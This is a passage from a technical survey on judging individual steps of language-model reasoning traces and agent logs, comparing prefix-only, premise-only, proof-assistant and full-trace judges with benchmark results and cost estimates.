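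The judge's instructions also affect how well it detects faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) varied the visible text and the instructions separately, using records of a simulated customer-support agent with planted faults. The score was the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged minus the share of matching clean runs that it flagged. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step and was told to check each one scored a perfect 1.00. The same model scored 0.69 when it saw the same text but was told to judge the reply. A judge that saw only the reply could not detect these faults, whatever its instructions.

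Judging a log one step at a time helps with some questions and not others. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested ways to find the cause of a failure in the logs of several cooperating agents. Step-by-step judging was best at finding the step where things went wrong, while judging the whole log at once did worse than random guessing. But judging the whole log was about 19 to 25 percentage points better than step-by-step judging at naming the agent responsible. All the methods did better when the judge also had the correct answer to the task, so information about the outcome can help as well as mislead.

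### Later tests

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated Do and colleagues' comparison. Some newer work has a judge grade one step per request, such as the training method in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), with a prompt about the "CURRENT STEP". But such a prompt may still include the later steps.

The closest later test is in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labelers had approved every step. In each solution, they had a language model rewrite a middle step so that it no longer followed, for example by changing a number or reversing an operation. A judge then saw the solution up to and including the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. Mittal and Arike repeated the test with the original step to measure false alarms.

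| Judge | Planted errors caught, prefix only | Sound steps rejected, prefix only | Flawless solutions rejected, whole solution visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

Prefix-only judges can therefore catch most errors of this kind, but they also reject many sound steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but rejected nearly three in ten sound steps. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best overall, with a gap of 81.6 percentage points between the share of errors it caught and the share of sound steps it rejected. It did better on steps full of symbols than on steps written mostly in words. It caught 93.1% of errors that changed only a number, compared with 81.1% of errors that moderately reworded the step.

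The last column comes from a different task, in which the judge read the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. Its rates are not comparable with the others because a whole solution, with a median of 13 steps, gives a judge many more chances to raise a false alarm than one step does. The difference is therefore not strong evidence for prefix-only judging.

When the goal is a verdict on the whole solution, CaSE's roll-up could reject more flawless solutions than a judge that reads each one in full. Suppose o4-mini rejected 10.4% of sound steps at every position, with each error independent of the others. It would then approve all 13 steps of a flawless solution only about 24% of the time, and the roll-up would fail the other 76%. The same model rejected 40.4% of flawless solutions when it read each one in full. Its mistakes are probably not independent, so 76% is likely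 too high, but a tester should still measure the false-alarm rate on whole solutions before using the roll-up.

### Filtering training data

Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Other researchers had built s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with worked solutions, by selecting for difficulty, diversity and quality from a pool of 159,000 solutions by Google's Gemini. Do and colleagues selected 1,000 solutions from the same pool in which CaSE had approved every step for relevance and coherence. They then trained models of three sizes on each set.

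| Model size | Trained on s1K | Trained on CaSE selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 16.67% | 18.89% |
| 8 billion | 18.89% | 24.44% |
| 32 billion | 30.00% | 36.67% |

The figures are the percentages of final answers that were correct. All are multiples of one ninetieth, which would fit three attempts at each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME. If so, the gains are two, five and six more correct answers out of 90. Do and colleagues also report gains over random selection and gains on two other benchmarks.

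In a second experiment, they deleted individual steps that failed from a newer version of s1K, which has solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1. This also helped, but less than selecting whole solutions. One possible reason is that deleting a step changes the prefix of every step after it. CaSE may have approved a later step because of something in a deleted step, which the student model never sees.

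These results suggest that relevance and coherence are useful criteria for selecting training data. They don't show that hiding later steps improves the selection, because Do and colleagues didn't train a model on solutions that a full-trace judge had selected by the same criteria. Do and colleagues report that CaSE rated most of the trained models' solutions as more relevant and coherent, but that would be expected of models trained on solutions that CaSE had rated highly.

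When they also simply told two reasoning models to keep every step relevant and coherent, average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose by 1.1 percentage points. This is a very small effect, since one problem in a 30-problem set is worth 3.3 points.

### The cost of prefix-only judging

CaSE needs one call per step for each quality, so a 40-step trace takes 40 calls for one quality and 120 for all three. The judge also reads the early steps again and again. If the instructions have p tokens, the question q and each of N steps s, the judge reads

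N(p + q) + sN(N + 1)/2

tokens for each quality. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The next table assumes 300 tokens of instructions, a 100-token question and 50 tokens per step.

| Method, for one quality and 40 steps | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once, one sample | 1 | 2,400 |
| Whole trace at once, eight samples | 8 | 19,200 |
| Prefix only, one call per step | 40 | 57,000 |
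| Whole trace visible, one call per step | 40 | 96,000 |

Prefix-only judging takes about 24 times as many input tokens as a single full-trace call, but only three times as many as the eight-sample baseline. It takes fewer than the control group that a clean test of hindsight would need, where the judge reads the entire trace 40 times. Judging all three qualities would take 171,000 input tokens, plus the judge's output.

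Judging each step on the text before it is affordable for short traces. Murugaboopathy and colleagues list a cost of $0.30 for their test on 1,000 PRM800K steps with GPT-5-mini. But traces in that dataset average fewer than seven steps, and reasoning models can write hundreds. *TRACES* reported averages of 469 steps per trace and 28 tokens per step for one model on AIME problems. For a trace of that size, the judge would read about 3.3 million tokens for each quality it assesses. Judging step by step can also be slow. In tests on agent logs, *StepFinder* (2026) found that it took roughly ten times as long as the paper's own method, which generates no text.

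Each prefix begins with the previous one, so testers can avoid most of the rereading by using a system that stores its work on text it has already processed. They could also cut the number of calls by two-thirds by asking about all three qualities in one request, although the answer to one question might then influence the next.

A trained scorer can avoid the repetition. Xia and colleagues replaced the output layer of several language models with one that labels each step as positive, neutral or negative, and read the label at the step's last token. These models process text from left to right, so nothing after that token can affect the score. A single pass over the trace therefore scores every step using only the text up to the end of that step.

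Xia and colleagues' best scorer reached a step-level macro-F1 of 77.5 out of 100 at finding invalid steps, compared with 61.0 for prompted GPT-4. None of their scorers got above 59.7 at finding redundant steps, which are correct but don't help solve the problem. They attribute this to the ambiguity of redundancy, though the scorers' inability to see later steps may also contribute.

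## Judging each step on its premises alone

In prefix-only judging, the judge sees every earlier step, even those irrelevant to the step being judged, but no later text. A stricter method shows the judge only the step's premises, meaning the parts of the question and the earlier steps that the step relies on. In the pen problem, S4 ("83 ÷ 9 = 9.2, so 9 full bags") takes the bag size from the question and the 83 from S2, so the judge doesn't need the multiplication in S1 or the boxes in S3.

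### Finding the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues call a trace with premises attached to every step a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. A step's premises must meet two conditions. Verifiability means that a judge can check the step from its premises alone. Minimality means that the judge can no longer check it if any one premise is missing. Let P be the premises of a step s, and let F(s | P) be 1 if P is enough to check s and 0 if it is not. Then

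F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

The question and S2 together meet both conditions for S4's premises. The 83 in S4 comes from S2 and the 9 comes from the question, so a judge needs both to check the step. Adding S1 and S3 would leave S4 checkable, but the set would no longer be minimal. F measures only whether a judge can check a step, so S2 has good premises even though it is wrong.

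A step can have more than one minimal set of premises. For example, if a trace contains two calculations of the same total, a later step could use either result. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which defines premises in almost the same way, picks one of the minimal sets in such cases.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two ways for a language model to find premises. In the first, the model reads the question, the steps so far and the new step, and lists all the premises at once. In the second, it looks at one earlier step at a time and decides whether the new step relies on it. Neither method shows the model any later text. The pairwise method needs far more calls, 780 for a 40-step trace compared with 40. It also tends to include the premises of a premise. On grade-school solutions with correct answers, it raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of true premises found) from 94% to 99%, but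 lowered its precision (the share of listed premises that are true) from 89% to 75%. On solutions with planted errors, both recall and precision fell.

The next table gives the all-at-once method's recall and then precision, in percent, on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), Orca-Math (word problems) and MetaMathQA (a synthetic training set).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
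| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 / 66 | 82 / 51 | 80 / 55 | 81 / 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 / 81 | 97 / 70 | 97 / 71 | 96 / 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 / 67 | 60 / 56 | 73 / 63 | 62 / 56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 / 84 | 89 / 73 | 91 / 74 | 91 / 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 / 73 | 69 / 58 | 74 / 60 | 77 / 61 |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 86 | 90 / 69 | 92 / 71 | 90 / 75 |

The larger models find nearly all the premises but also list many steps that aren't premises, especially on harder problems.

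These figures come from PERL, a dataset that Mukherjee and colleagues built from solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. It has 203 solutions with correct answers, 214 with wrong answers, and 190 in which GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels. It was given the whole solution and, when labelling errors, the correct answer too, so these labels may also contain hindsight. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five.

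### From premises to labels

PARC checks each step twice. For arithmetic, the judge is given only the step and checks for a wrong calculation. For logic, it is given the question, the premises and the step, and checks whether the step follows, assuming the premises are true. A program then searches the graph of premises for steps that passed both checks but have a wrong premise, and relabels them as carried errors.

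| Step | Premises | Result of the two checks | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 12 × 8 = 96 | Question | Passes | Correct |
| S2: 96 − 15 = 83 | Question, S1 | Fails on arithmetic | Native error |
| S3: 83 ÷ 8 = 10.375, 10 boxes | Question, S2 | Passes | Carried error |
| S4: 83 ÷ 9 = 9.2, 9 bags | Question, S2 | Passes | Carried error |

The graph also lets PARC accept corrections. If the pen solution ends with the correction "96 − 15 is 81, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9", PARC labels that step correct even though it contradicts S2, because its premises are the question and S1, which are both sound.

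### How much the premises help

Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a baseline in which the judge reads the question and all the steps so far, then picks a label. The baseline judge already sees no later steps, so hiding them can't explain any of the difference. The table gives the percentage of steps each method labelled correctly, baseline first. For PARC, each model found its own premises. Arithmetic and logic errors count as one category.

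| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 65.4 | 56.3 → 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.6 → 79.4 | 65.1 → 75.6 | 63.1 → 70.3 | 65.0 → 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
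| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 → 72.3 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 64.6 → 69.9 | 64.5 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarize the gain as 6 to 16 percentage points, though the full results range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17. They attribute the gain to removing irrelevant earlier text, but there was little to remove. Solutions in PERL average 7.3 steps, so a typical step has about three steps before it, and the average step has 1.5 premises.

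Much of PARC's gain is on carried errors. In GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o labelled 13% of carried errors correctly as a baseline judge and 45% under PARC. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 55% on native errors and fell from 96% to 94% on correct steps. To label a carried error, the baseline judge has to notice that an earlier step was wrong, but its prompt tells it to focus only on whether the current step is valid. If it followed that instruction literally, it would pass every carried error. Under PARC, the judge doesn't have to notice the earlier error because the graph search assigns the carried-error label.

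PARC is also stricter, because a step can fail either of two checks. This hurts weak judges most. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 51%.

An older experiment better isolates the effect of irrelevant text. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format called Natural Program, in which the model numbers the facts in the question and then begins each step with a label that cites its premises, such as "#5 (by #1 #4)". Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge steps in this format, giving it either all the earlier text or only the cited premises. The rest of the set-up was the same, including one worked example in the prompt.

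With all the earlier text, the judge accepted 66% of valid solutions and caught 48% of flawed ones. With only the cited premises, it accepted 85% and caught 54%. Since both rates rose, a change in strictness can't explain the improvement. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 69%, and on GSM8K from 60% to 84%. However, accuracy with only the cited premises fell to 53% when Ling and colleagues removed the worked example from the prompt, so the example mattered at least as much as limiting the judge to those premises. Accuracy did not improve on a task that requires joining the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because every step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there is nothing to remove.

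Irrelevant earlier text distracted a 2023 model. It probably no longer distracts a frontier model over seven short steps, but a trace of several hundred steps contains much more irrelevant text.

### When a premise is missing

The main weakness of premise-only judging is that one missed premise can make a sound step look unsupported. In an example from Ling and colleagues, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the second fact, and the judge rejected the step because the 0.81 had no source. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the citation was wrong, but it is a false alarm for a tester who wants to know whether the reasoning was right. In PARC, the graph search would also mark every step built on the rejected one as a carried error.

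A model is more likely to miss a premise when a step has several. If it finds each premise 90% of the time, independently, it finds both premises of a two-premise step only 81% of the time. Missed premises had a modest effect in PERL. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference premises instead of its own, its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MetaMathQA and 2.6 on Orca-Math, barely changed on MATH and fell by about a point on GSM8K. But these solutions are short. *When the Chain Breaks* cites PARC's 90% recall to justify using the same method in its tool on traces of up to a hundred steps or more, although finding premises is probably harder when there are more steps to search.

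Mukherjee and colleagues therefore treat recall as the measure that matters and extra premises as harmless. Extra premises are harmless in the logic check, where they only give the judge more to read, but they can do harm in the graph search. For example, if the model listed S2 as a premise of the correction "96 − 15 is 81", the search would mark the correction as a carried error.

One remedy is to use separate lists of premises for the judge and the graph search. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has a model give each link a confidence between 0 and 1 and leave out links below 0.3. A tester could show the judge every premise on such a list but let the graph search follow only high-confidence links.

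A second remedy is to recheck steps that fail the logic check. The tester can show a model the full prefix and ask it to identify any earlier step that supplies what is missing. The judge then rechecks the step with that earlier one added to its premises. If the failed step now passes, the fault was in the premise list. This adds little computation because it applies only to rejected steps. Accepting any step that passes with the full prefix would be riskier, since PARC's baseline judges passed many wrong steps when given the full prefix.

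Some steps have no premises in the trace. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks*, a model recalls the Hubble telescope's launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from its premise, and nothing earlier in the trace contradicts the date. The tool handles such claims separately, by searching the web for evidence.

### Keeping only the sound steps

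PARC hides irrelevant steps from the judge but still shows it wrong ones. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, which instead judges each step on the question and the earlier steps already found sound, whether or not they are relevant.

A judge is often unsure whether a step is sound. ARES deals with this by going through the trace many times. On each pass, the judge estimates the probability that the first step follows from the question, and the program keeps the step with that probability. The judge then evaluates the second step based on what the program has kept, and so on to the end. A step's score is its average probability over all the passes.

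In the pen problem, suppose the judge gives S2 a probability of 0.05, so the program keeps S2 on one pass in twenty. If the judge gives S4 0.95 when S2 is kept and 0.02 when it isn't, the score for S4 is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.07. A judge that saw the full prefix would have given S4 0.95.

For a trace of m steps, the number of passes N needed is

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

which ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of the value that endless passes would give. Ten steps with ε and δ both at 0.1 need 265 passes, although the program can reuse the judge's answer whenever the same premises recur. The guarantee covers only the sampling error. If the judge wrongly believes that 96 − 15 is 83, more passes just make the wrong score more precise.

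You et al. tested ARES on synthetic chains of rules, such as "from A, derive B", with one rule removed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES reached a macro-F1 of 0.903, compared with 0.491 for a judge that saw all the earlier claims. In one chain, claim 7 uses a rule that doesn't exist, and claim 8 applies a real rule to the result. Both methods reject claim 7, but only ARES rejects claim 8.

Much of that gap comes from the definition of an error. The reference labels follow the strict convention, which counts carried errors as wrong. A judge that sees all the earlier claims and checks only whether the next one follows applies the conditional convention, under which claim 8 is right. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary model reasoning, ARES scored 0.640 against 0.596 on the first and 0.708 against 0.699 on the second, where the difference is well within the noise. You and colleagues say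 that errors propagate less in such data and that annotators don't always mark propagated errors.

### Checking steps with a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean automatically limit what each step can rely on. At each point in a proof, Lean tracks the goal and the facts in scope, and accepts a step only if it follows from those facts. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a statement can be true in general but unusable at a given point in the proof. Some of the facts in scope may be irrelevant to the step, but they can't make Lean accept a bad proof.

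In the pen problem, S2 becomes the statement 96 − 15 = 83, which has no proof. S4 becomes "if there are 83 good pens, 83 divided by 9 gives 9 full bags", which Lean can prove. Lean therefore accepts S4, as the conditional convention does, and a premise graph is still needed to show that S4 rests on an error. A prompt in *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) combines Lean with a premise graph by turning each proof step into a separate Lean statement with a list of the earlier steps it depends on.

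Ordinary traces aren't written in Lean, so a model has to translate them. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a Lean statement for each step of a solution, then had a second model try up to 16 times to prove it. A step could end up proved, unproved, impossible to translate, or not in need of checking. They collected 30,809 statements from 500 competition-style problems, and the second model proved 81.2% of them.

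A proof is strong evidence for a step if the translation is right. Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence against the step, because the translation may be wrong or the prover too weak. Liu and colleagues considered the results too noisy to score single steps, so they trained a small network to turn the sequence of results into one score for the whole solution. Using this score with a process reward model to choose among five attempts by Llama 3.1 gave a correct answer on 60.0% of competition-style problems, compared with 58.1% for the reward model alone.

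*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a failed proof can be weak evidence that a step is wrong. The researchers split textbook solutions to 3,015 calculus and analysis exercises into 26,116 small proof tasks, each with a goal and the facts available at that point. Earlier results count as given, so one failure doesn't affect the next task. An automatic solver and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol together proved 29.6% of the tasks in a simple proof language made for the benchmark. Every task has a proof in Lean, so a tester who treated "unproved" as "wrong" would have wrongly rejected 70% of the steps.

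*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which checks reasoning about computer programs, notes that mistranslating a correct step produces a false error, while mistranslating a flawed step can hide a real one. For example, a model that translates S2 as 96 − 15 = 81 has corrected the mistake the tester was looking for. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks students' proofs, guards against this by translating the Lean version back into plain language so that students can see how each step was translated.

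*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler language than Lean so that it can check ordinary traces. Each translated step lists its premises, and a program rejects any step that cites a later step and runs the calculations itself. For other inferences, the system gives a model the premises, the rule and the conclusion, and the model checks whether the conclusion follows. On grade-school solutions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the system accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

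How much the program can check depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the calculation checks on AIME problems but only 2.8% on puzzles about family relationships, where a model had to judge nearly everything.

Zhong and colleagues also limit what the translator can see. One model first extracts the facts and constraints from the question without reading the trace, so that it can't drop a constraint that the trace violates. A second model then translates the whole trace at once, so a later step could still affect how it translates an earlier one. Translating each step from its prefix alone would prevent this, but would require one model call per step.

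## When the judge should see later steps

Prefix-only and premise-only judging hide later steps because those steps can bias the judge, but later steps can also be useful evidence. They can show that an odd-looking step was needed, or that the model corrected its own mistake. They can also expose a mistake that the judge missed. For example, if a model subtracts in the wrong order and later gets a negative number of pens, the judge has a reason to recheck the subtraction.

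Reasoning models often change course and correct their own mistakes. Many scoring rules, however, rate a solution by its worst step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses such a rule and notes that it holds only when the model never backtracks, because a later step may correct an earlier one. Yang and colleagues found reward models rejecting solutions because of mistakes the solver had already corrected.

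When a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, prefix-only labels can still be accurate, with the mistake marked wrong and the correction marked right. But a tester may be wrong to fail the whole solution because of that one step. Someone has to read the later steps to know whether the mistake carried through to the answer.

### A judge that reads the whole trace

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a judge that uses later steps. Their Global Perspective Process Reward Model reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdict on each, the current step and all the later steps. At S3 of the pen problem, it would see the question and this:

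- Earlier steps: 12 × 8 = 96 (correct); 96 − 15 = 83 (incorrect).
- Step to judge: 83 ÷ 8 = 10.375, so the good pens would fill 10 boxes.
- Later steps: 83 ÷ 9 = 9.2, so 9 full bags.

Before it labels the step, the model writes an analysis with four checks:

- Look-back: is the step consistent with the earlier steps?
- Look-ahead: do the later steps make reasonable use of it?
- Self-check: are its logic and arithmetic right?
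- Problem alignment: does it still serve the question?

Only the look-ahead check needs later text. A prefix-only judge could also carry its verdicts forward to later steps, as long as it reached them without seeing later text. GPRM's verdicts don't meet that condition because it saw the rest of the solution each time.

Training has two stages. In the first, a much larger teacher model inserts errors into 80,000 solutions, adjusts the later steps to match, and writes the four-part analyses that GPRM learns to imitate. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 hard cases from PRM800K, with a reward for each label that matches the human label. Solutions in PRM800K stop at the first error, so the teacher writes up to five continuations and keeps only those that end in a wrong answer.

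That last choice is odd for a judge meant to account for backtracking, because the second stage gives GPRM no examples of a wrong step that the solver later repairs. GPRM could learn to treat a wrong ending as a sign of an earlier error. This would often work, but it is close to the hindsight that prefix-only judging is designed to prevent.

In the main result, the judge located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases without seeing later steps, misplaced it in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When the judge saw later steps, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the judge no longer penalizing detours. They don't say which test set the percentages come from or how many of the cases contained detours, so their explanation is hard to check.

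The advantage is smaller in their main results. ProcessBench scores a judge by an F1 that combines the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error with the share of sound solutions it accepts. The 4-billion-parameter GPRM averages 74.3, the same as GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter judge that doesn't read later steps. The 14-billion-parameter GPRM gets 75.8, a lead of 1.5 points over GenPRM. The 5.4-point lead in the paper's abstract is over a weaker judge, R-PRM. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model from 2024 with no special training for this task, scores 87.9. GPRM does better on PRMBench, where the 4B version scores 73.9, compared with 67.4 for GenPRM and 68.8 for o1-mini.

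### What happens without the later steps

Models differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of later text. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also removed parts of their own 4B model after the first training stage.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| No later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| Neither | 66.2 | 57.0 |
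| No self-check | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| No problem alignment | 69.9 | 64.7 |

Removing the later steps lowers GPRM's score on ProcessBench by 16 points. The drop comes from GPRM having learned to rely on those steps, not from prefix-only judging in general, since GenPRM reaches 74.3 without them. The paper describes the two versions of GPRM as identical except for the later text. If that means the researchers didn't retrain the model, the test put it at a disadvantage. In GPRM's training data, the space after the current step is empty only when that step is the last one, so removing the later steps would make every step look like the end of a solution.

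The loss on PRMBench is only 1.3 points. On PRMBench the model must find all the wrong steps, while on ProcessBench it must find only the first. So later steps may help the model choose among suspicious steps more than they help it judge each one. The earlier verdicts also help less than they seem to, since removing them makes no real difference on ProcessBench once the later steps are gone.

The cost analysis overstates the benefit of including later steps. It gives the gain in average score on the two benchmarks as 61.6 to 72.6, but 61.6 is the average with both later steps and earlier verdicts removed. With only later steps removed, the average is 64.0, so including them adds about 9 points, not 11.

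For finished solutions, including the later steps uses only 9.6% more tokens, but the time per problem rises by 42%, from 12.5 to 17.8 seconds. The increase in tokens is much larger when the judge has to choose each next step of a solution that a model is still writing. No later steps exist yet, so the model must first write an ending for each of eight candidates. The judge therefore sees only one way the solution might continue from each candidate, which may differ from what the model writes next. This method used 71.7% more tokens and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 55.0%.

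### Reading backwards and learning from the outcome

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, give a scorer later text by reversing the trace. Their system, BiPRM, runs the same model twice in parallel. The forward pass scores a step from the question and the earlier steps. The backward pass gets the steps in reverse order, so it scores the step from the question and the later ones. A small extra network sets a weight w for each step, and the final score is

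w × forward score + (1 − w) × backward score.

At S2, the backward pass has processed S4 and S3 but not S1, so it doesn't have the step that produced the 96. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BiPRM raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 24.6 to 30.2, still far below GPRM. The forward pass was more accurate late in a trace, while the backward pass was more accurate early in it. Each did best where it had processed the most text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from more context of any kind.

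Zhang, Gao and colleagues use a proof by induction as an example of why a judge needs later steps. They say that checking the hypothesis in step 2 requires steps 3 and 4. The example is weak because an induction hypothesis is an assumption, and a judge can accept it as one without knowing whether the proof will succeed.

Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) present in *Linking Process to Outcome*, uses the outcome only in training. For each step t, the model estimates h(t), the probability that the solution enters a "wrong state" at that step, given that it hasn't already done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that a solution of T steps ends correctly is then

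(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)).

The scorer reads only the question and the steps up to t, so it follows the information rule. But it is trained to identify bad steps from how solutions ended. A mistake never counts as a wrong state if the solver later repairs it or it happens not to matter. If the pen solution were in the training data, its correct answer would push h(2) towards zero and train the model to treat S2 as fine.

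That is acceptable for finding answers, though a tester who wants to count wrong steps needs a different score. When the method guided a search over 500 competition-style problems with 100 candidates at a time, a small model solved 63.0% of them, compared with 58.0% under an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data.

### Fresh continuations and the real ending

Another way to use the outcome is to score a step by how often new continuations from it reach the right answer. If c of K continuations succeed, the soft estimate of the step's value is c/K. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight continuations from S2 reach the right answer, 9, the soft estimate is 0.875 and the hard estimate is 1.

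Continuations show where a step could lead, while the real ending shows what the solver did with it. The two differ when the solver makes an unrelated mistake later. If the pen solution had a correct S2 but then got the division wrong, its real ending would be wrong, but most continuations from S2 would still reach 9, so they would give a fairer view of S2. But only the real trace can show whether the solver ever used the boxes in S3.

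In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways that continuations mislabel steps. A capable model may correct a wrong step and reach the right answer, or a weak model may make a mistake after a correct step and reach the wrong one. To reduce the first problem, they had a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step being scored. When a general 7-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, this raised the labels' F1 against the human labels in PRM800K from 0.521 to 0.685.

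Before this correction, labels from a general 32-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.549, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had an F1 of 0.698. This fits the idea that stronger models repair more mistakes, which then go undetected, though the two models also differ in training. The correction wouldn't help with S2, because a continuation can divide 83 by 9 and get the right answer without fixing the subtraction.

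Labelling steps with continuations also takes a lot of compute, and the labels become less consistent on long traces. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU-hours to label close to a million steps this way, and found that labels from two different models agreed less as solutions got longer. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) treats finding errors and estimating value as separate tasks. Its model first labels a step for mathematical and consistency errors, then uses those labels to compute a reward.

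### Finding where an agent went wrong

Later steps matter more when the judge is trying to explain why a run failed. An agent's log records its messages, its tool use and the results, often over dozens of steps. Who&When, the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. A program designed most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

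Each label names an agent and a "decisive error", defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The definition assumes that everything after the corrected step also goes right. Taken literally, this would usually make the first mistake of any kind the decisive error, since a run with no further mistakes should succeed. In practice, annotators looked for mistakes severe enough to cause the failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

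The benchmark tested three ways for a judge to read a log. The judge can read the whole log at once. It can go step by step and stop at the first step it labels a mistake. Or it can pick which half of the log contains the error, then repeat this with the chosen half until one step is left. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, first when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task and then when it was.

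| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 → 54.3 | 53.4 → 55.2 | 13.5 → 12.5 | 3.5 → 5.3 |
| Step by step | 26.0 → 35.2 | 32.8 → 34.5 | 15.3 → 25.5 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 → 44.1 | 36.2 → 51.7 | 16.6 → 24.0 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

Without the correct answer, none of the methods beat random guessing at naming the step in the generated systems. According to the paper's text, the answer helped in every case, but its table shows nine gains, two losses and a tie. The differences on Magentic-One are also tiny when counted in logs, since a score of 8.8% is about five logs and 3.5% is two.

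Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may take many turns. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Judges that read the whole log also do better when near misses count as correct. On Magentic-One, they picked a step within five steps of the error in 43.1% of logs, compared with 33.6% for judges that read step by step.

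Combining the two views worked best. The judge first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through that agent's turns step by step. Its step accuracy on Magentic-One was 12.3%, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone, but it used 70% more tokens.

A prefix-only judge, which reads step by step and stops at the first mistake, is at a disadvantage when the task is to find the critical error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) reports 381 local errors marked by annotators in 50 failed logs, or 7.6 per log, with only one critical error in each. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 61.9%, and 6.6% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In one harmless case, the agent counted four search results as two but never used the count. Even a perfect prefix-only judge would stop at such an error and score zero for that log, although the mistake was real.

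### Newer results on agent logs

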